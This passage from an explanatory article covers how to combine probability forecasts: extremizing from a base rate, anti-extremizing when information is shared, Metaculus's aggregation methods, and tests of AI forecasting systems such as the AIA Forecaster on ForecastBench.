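Only the second term depends on the forecast, so extremizing helps if it moves the forecast closer to π. The break-even frequency is the midpoint between the old and new forecasts, so extremizing from 0.738 to 0.825 in the worked example helps only if such events happen more than 78% of the time.

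Suppose extremizing moves the forecast for a group of events from 73.8% to 82.5%. If the events happen 82.5% of the time, the expected score improves by 0.008. If they happen 73.8% of the time, the original forecast was already calibrated, and extremizing worsens the score by the same amount. If they happen only half the time, the score worsens by 0.049, more than six times as much.

Extremizing is risky for a crowd that is often on the wrong side of 50%. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* compares 21 aggregation methods on three datasets. A method that extremizes the mean did better than most others on all three, but the paper explains that this is expected when the average judgement is usually on the right side of 50%.

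### Starting from the base rate

The project's formula pushes away from 50%, which is the right starting point only if 50% is what a well-informed person would say before seeing any specific evidence. Satopää and Ungar therefore define extremizing as a move away from the base rate. In odds, the corrected formula is

new odds = base odds × (pooled odds / base odds)^a

Suppose that events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and that several forecasters all put this one at 20%. They evidently have some reason to think it more likely than usual. With a = 1.5, pushing away from 50% lowers the forecast to 11%, which discards nearly all of their information. Pushing away from the base rate raises it to 27%. If the forecasters have different reasons from one another, 27% is the more sensible forecast.

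Many geopolitical questions have no obvious base rate. The Bayesian aggregator in the Bias-Information-Noise study used a base rate of 50% by default. Satopää and colleagues also tried using the average forecast on a question's third day, with very similar results. The choice may matter more for sets of questions about rare events.

There is also a theoretical case for using the base rate. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) study how well a method performs in the worst case, when an adversary chooses what each expert knows. They measure how much the method improves on the squared error of reporting the base rate, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' information could achieve.

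If the adversary can choose anything, no method guarantees any improvement. For example, two experts might each see a random bit, and the outcome might depend on whether the bits match. Each expert can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that each expert's information is worth less when one already has the others'. The table gives some of the resulting guarantees.

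| Experts | One expert at random | Average | Upper limit for any method without the base rate | Average, extremized from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

When the base rate is unknown, no method can guarantee much better results than averaging. Extremizing with a known base rate does better than any method that doesn't use the base rate. The theorem therefore doesn't support pushing forecasts away from 50% when the true base rate is unknown.

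Neyman and Roughgarden's method doesn't provide a ready-made exponent. It multiplies the distance between the average and the base rate by a factor that approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Because the method is for quantities of any size, not just probabilities, its result can exceed 100%. With a base rate of 50% and an average of 90%, a factor of 1.73 would give 119%.

### When the average is already too extreme

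The best pooled forecast is sometimes closer to the base rate than the average forecast is. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) calls moving the average toward the base rate "anti-extremizing" and shows that shared information can make it necessary.

In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default on a loan. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, which gives an estimate of 50%. Each then sees the outcomes of two earlier loans, one of which is the same for both experts. The first expert sees two defaults and estimates 3/4, while the second sees one default and one repayment and estimates 1/2. The shared loan must have been a default, since the first expert saw only defaults.

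Together the experts have seen two defaults in three loans, which justifies a forecast of 3/5. Their average is 0.625, which is slightly too high because it counts the shared default twice. Extremizing with a = 1.5 would raise it to 0.68, which is even further from 3/5. If the experts had instead seen four separate loans with three defaults, the right forecast would have been 0.667, and a small amount of extremizing would have improved the average.

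More generally, Lichtendahl and colleagues find that the more information experts share, the less a decision-maker should extremize their average forecast, and the more often the average should move back towards the base rate instead. In one of their models, it should sometimes move back even when the experts share only the base rate. As in Neyman's coin example, a shared fact and two separate facts can produce the same pair of forecasts, so the decision-maker can't tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

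Statistical models trained on the same data clearly share information. Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three machine-learning models' forecasts of defaults on about a million home loans, and of defects in about 73,000 used cars. The base rates were 8.5% and 12.3%, far from 50%. Their method, which accounts for both the base rate and the correlation between forecasts, was more accurate than the existing methods they tested.

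### Probabilities that don't add up

The logit pool has a further drawback on questions with several possible answers, which is that its probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three candidates will win an election. One forecaster gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Averaging the log-odds separately for each candidate gives 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. Anyone who sold a bet on each candidate at those prices, with each bet paying a dollar if it won, would take in 90 cents and pay out a dollar whoever won. The mean pool gives 45%, 45% and 10%, which add up to 100%.

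Neyman and Roughgarden cite a theorem that generalizes this objection. Weighted averaging of probabilities is the only method with two attractive properties: it keeps any forecast everyone agrees on, and each event's pooled probability depends only on the forecasts for that event.

The simplest remedy is to rescale the logit pool's numbers to add up to 100%, which gives 44.4%, 44.4% and 11.1%. But the third candidate then has an 11.1% chance even though both forecasters said 10%, so the pool no longer preserves a probability that all the forecasters agree on.

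Extremizing the mean pool creates the same problem. Applying a = 1.5 to each candidate separately turns 45%, 45% and 10% into 42.5%, 42.5% and 3.6%, which add up to 89%. The objection therefore applies at least as much to extremizing each answer separately as to averaging log-odds. Raising all three probabilities to the power 1.5 and then rescaling them gives 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%, which add up to 100% and are further from an even split than the original forecast.

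Neyman and Roughgarden also doubt that such properties are a good basis for choosing a method, because methods with them are rarely the best way to combine experts' knowledge in realistic cases. The problem doesn't arise for a single yes/no question, since both pools give "yes" and "no" probabilities that add up to 1, whether or not they are extremized.

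## Do Metaculus and AI forecasting systems use the method, and does it help them?

Metaculus, a website where thousands of volunteers forecast public events, favours recent forecasts in its main forecast, as the Good Judgment Project did, but it doesn't give accurate forecasters more weight or extremize. AI forecasting systems have less need to favour recent forecasts, because they can make a new one whenever they need it. Some of them extremize, with mixed results.

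### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus defines its main forecast, the Community Prediction, as a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, explains that a forecast's weight depends on how many others came after it, not on its age in days.

As of 2021, Metaculus weighted forecasts in proportion to e^√n, where n is a forecast's position from oldest to newest, with one forecast counted per person. Among 100 forecasters, someone 19 places behind the newest forecast had 37% of its weight, and someone 51 places behind had 5%. Among 400 forecasters, the weight fell to 37% after 39 places. Quadrupling the crowd thus roughly doubled the number of recent forecasts that carried substantial weight, whereas the Good Judgment Project kept a fixed share of the forecasts.

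Metaculus used to run a second algorithm, the Metaculus Prediction, which was much closer to the project's method. According to Metaculus, it weighted people by past performance and extremized the result to correct for human biases. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024, and users can now see it only in a separate tool.

The extra steps brought small gains. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108, on the 0–1 scale used throughout this section. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127 respectively across all questions, a difference of 4%. The Community Prediction already gives recent forecasts more weight, so these figures measure only the effect of the other steps.

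The Metaculus employee took 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters each and recalculated the Community Prediction using only the 5 to 30 people with the best records. These small groups almost always did worse than the whole crowd. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, two dozen superforecasters beat 430 ordinary forecasters. But the superforecasters worked in teams and updated often, while the best Metaculus users forecast casually and could leave old forecasts in place. Metaculus's reputation score also partly measures participation, so it may not have identified the most accurate people.

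### Extremizing Metaculus forecasts

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tested several pooling methods on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Sevilla took the extremizing factor from Neyman and Roughgarden's formula, which gives about √3, or 1.73, for a large crowd. The table shows the Brier scores with and without Metaculus's recency weights.

| Method | Without recency weights | With recency weights |
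|---|---|---|
| Mean pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Logit pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Logit pool, extremized from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Logit pool, extremized from a 36% base rate | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Recency weighting helped most, lowering every score by 10% to 12%. Extremizing away from 50% lowered the logit pool's score by another 3% to 4%. This matched the Metaculus Prediction's score of 0.111, though that score covers only 774 of the questions.

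Neyman and Roughgarden proved their result for averages of quantities, not log-odds, so it doesn't guarantee that 1.73 is a good exponent here. Neyman told Sevilla that the exponent should ultimately come from data. Still, 1.73 did as well as 1.55, the exponent Sevilla chose after seeing the outcomes, so the gain probably doesn't come just from tuning the exponent to these questions.

Extremizing from the base rate did even better. On Metaculus, 36% of the questions had resolved "yes". With a factor of 1.73, extremizing from 50% lowers a pooled forecast of 40% to 33%, while extremizing from 36% raises it to 43%. Sevilla calculated the base rate from the same questions, which no forecaster could have done at the time, and therefore calls the result "slightly misleading". The rate seemed fairly stable, though, so an earlier estimate might have worked almost as well.

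### Does it help when forecasters can see the crowd?

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens but shows it to forecasters later. Critics of extremizing argued that people who can see one another's forecasts share more information, so their pooled forecast should be extremized less.

They also pointed out that the crowd had changed. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards, so an exponent fitted to the older questions would correct a problem that had largely gone away. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some exponent will improve them in hindsight.

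Supporters replied that a community's confidence should change slowly, so recent questions are a reasonable guide to the next ones. An exponent of 1.5 had also improved forecasts on the latest 330 questions.

The fairest test in this debate fitted the exponent on the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the extremized forecasts scored only very slightly better, so by late 2021 extremizing probably offered Metaculus little. Extremizing can still help when forecasters see the combined forecast, though. Every trader in the superforecasters' market could see the price, and extremizing that price still made it 7% more accurate.

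### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater that averages several forecasts and then extremizes the average. The system runs OpenAI's language model o3 ten times independently. Each run searches the news, chooses its next search based on what it has found, and gives a probability.

A supervisor, another run of a language model, then reads the reasoning behind all ten forecasts, looks for disagreements and searches for facts that might resolve them. If the supervisor has high confidence in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.

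The last step is Platt scaling, a standard way of recalibrating probabilities:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The system sets the slope a to √3 and the intercept b to 0, so this step is the same as extremizing with an exponent of 1.73.

Alur and colleagues tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws yes/no questions from prediction markets and public datasets.

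| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten runs, revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1110 |

Averaging improved the score by 4%. Scaling improved it by 4% when applied to the supervisor's forecasts and by 6% when applied to the plain mean. The scaled mean and the full system both score 0.1076 in the paper, so it isn't clear how much the supervisor adds after scaling.

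The full system matched the superforecasters, since the difference between them was not statistically significant. Scaling also improves the superforecasters' forecasts, and the best slope in hindsight was 1.72, but the system kept its lead even against these scaled forecasts. The questions had already been resolved, so the search tool could have revealed some answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results did so, and their checks suggest that this barely affected the scores. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a 2026 article from the team that runs the benchmark, suggests that such results are no longer unusual.

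### Why extremize a language model?

Ten runs of one model share the same training and much of the same news. Their searches can differ, but averaging their forecasts mainly removes random variation, and most of the benefit comes from the first five runs. It pools much less separate knowledge than averaging the forecasts of thousands of people does. The usual argument for extremizing is that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, so it applies only weakly here.

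Alur and colleagues give a different reason, which is that language models hedge. A model may forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%, or 95% when the outcome is certain. They think the likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer, but they don't test this. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

Their published examples don't show much. In one, the model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, after finding that the index had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but one outcome doesn't show that 60% was too low. Moving all the forecasts away from 50% improved the average score, which is better evidence that the model was underconfident.

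The right exponent depends on the reason for extremizing. An exponent meant to combine separate knowledge should depend on how many forecasters there are and how much their information overlaps. If the aim is to correct hedging, the exponent should depend on the model and the prompt, and adding more runs of the same model shouldn't change it much.

The slope of √3 came from the first kind of argument. Alur and colleagues took it from a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid fitting a slope to their own test questions, but the theorem doesn't cover a model's tendency to hedge. In hindsight, the best slope for the system was 2.27.

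### Platt scaling and extremizing

Alur and colleagues also prove that Platt scaling is a more general form of extremizing. The project's formula multiplies the log-odds by *a*, so it is Platt scaling with an intercept of 0. Applying the same scaling to a logit pool gives the extremized logit pool.

The intercept moves every forecast towards "yes" or "no". It can also correct for the base rate, because extremizing from a base rate is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of a and an intercept of (1 − a) times the base rate's log-odds. For Sevilla's 36% base rate and a slope of 1.73, the intercept is 0.42.

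Fitting the scaling to data instead of fixing it had mixed results. When Alur and colleagues fitted it on the other questions in the same benchmark, the score was 0.1071, slightly better than the 0.1076 from the fixed slope. When they fitted it on an older set of questions, the score was 0.1104, still better than the unscaled 0.1140, but the gain was only about half as large. A fitted correction may therefore need data from similar questions.

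### When the same slope did harm

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Bridgewater and MIT, found that scaling with the slope of √3 made forecasts slightly worse. The test used a newer model, GPT-5.1, with web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Scaling raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, or by 1.7%. The paper doesn't test whether this change is statistically significant.

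Yuan and colleagues appear to have scaled single runs, so this is not a direct test of the AIA Forecaster's method. They describe the scaled forecasts as ensemble means in one passage, but the score before scaling, 0.1517, is a single run's score. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1417, and the paper doesn't report its score after scaling.

The difference matters because scaling corrects a run's bias toward 50% but also exaggerates its random errors. Suppose the right probability is 80%, and two runs give 40% and 88%. Multiplying each run's log-odds by √3 moves them to 33% and 97%, and their average expected Brier score worsens from 0.243 to 0.284. Applying the same scaling to their mean moves it from 64% to 73%, and its expected score improves from 0.186 to 0.165.

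Yuan and colleagues' data suggest that single runs were very noisy. The team asked the model for the probability of each event and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add up to 100%, but for single runs they typically missed by about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76%. If the runs' random errors were independent, they would account for about 85% of the original squared error.

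GPT-5.1 may also have hedged less than o3 did. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, using about a year of earlier ForecastBench questions. When the small model could see related questions and their probabilities but not the reasoning behind them, it lowered the Brier score by only 2.7%. It could have learned to recalibrate the forecasts, so a simple correction for hedging would probably have helped little. When it could also see the reasoning, it lowered the score by 9.3%.

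The prompt could also have affected the result, since it included instructions for GPT-5.1 to be well calibrated and a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. Scaling the mean of ten GPT-5.1 runs would help separate these explanations. Until someone does so, the result is a good reason to test a slope of √3 on a new model before applying it, but it doesn't show that extremizing an average is a mistake.

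### Do AI systems need recency and accuracy weights?

An AI system can discard its old forecasts and run again, so it has little need for a decay rate, but it does need recent news. In a test on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when it made its forecasts, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25.

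Accuracy weights look more useful, at least in the simple form of leaving out weak systems. Metaculus compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with professional forecasters in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. For yes/no questions, it compares the median forecast of the ten best bots with the median of ten professionals. The Metaculus report on the spring 2026 tournament describes no extremizing or weighting within the teams.

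Metaculus picks the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot's record determines whether it gets full weight or none. The selection questions come from the same tournament, so this tests whether a bot's accuracy carries over to other questions, not whether it lasts from one season to the next.

The spring report also compared teams of different sizes. A score of 0 means equal to the professionals, and negative scores are worse. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores then fell as weaker bots joined, and levelled off at about 50 bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the same pattern in the next tournament. The top ten bots scored −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

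This is the opposite of what happened with Metaculus's human forecasters, where small groups of top performers did worse than the crowd. One likely reason is that many bots are near-copies of one another. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament, all with the same prompt. A median of the whole field gives a lot of weight to the mistakes these bots share.

The bot team's score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 while Metaculus combined the bots' forecasts with the same simple median, so the improvement doesn't seem to have depended on Metaculus's pooling method. However, some bots average several runs or models before they submit a forecast, and some may extremize too.

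Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement one another, instead of simply adding the next-best bot. The contribution weights from the Good Judgment Project's data rest on a similar idea, since they depend on how much each person improves the crowd's forecast and not just on how accurate that person is.

Alur and colleagues fitted graded weights, but for only two forecasters, the AIA Forecaster and a prediction market. On 1,610 questions about economics, politics and technology, the market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126 (lower is better). The best combination gave the AIA Forecaster a third of the weight and scored 0.106 on held-out questions, so including the less accurate forecaster still helped. On 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster was more accurate than the market and received 87% of the weight, but the combination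 scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster's 0.075 alone.
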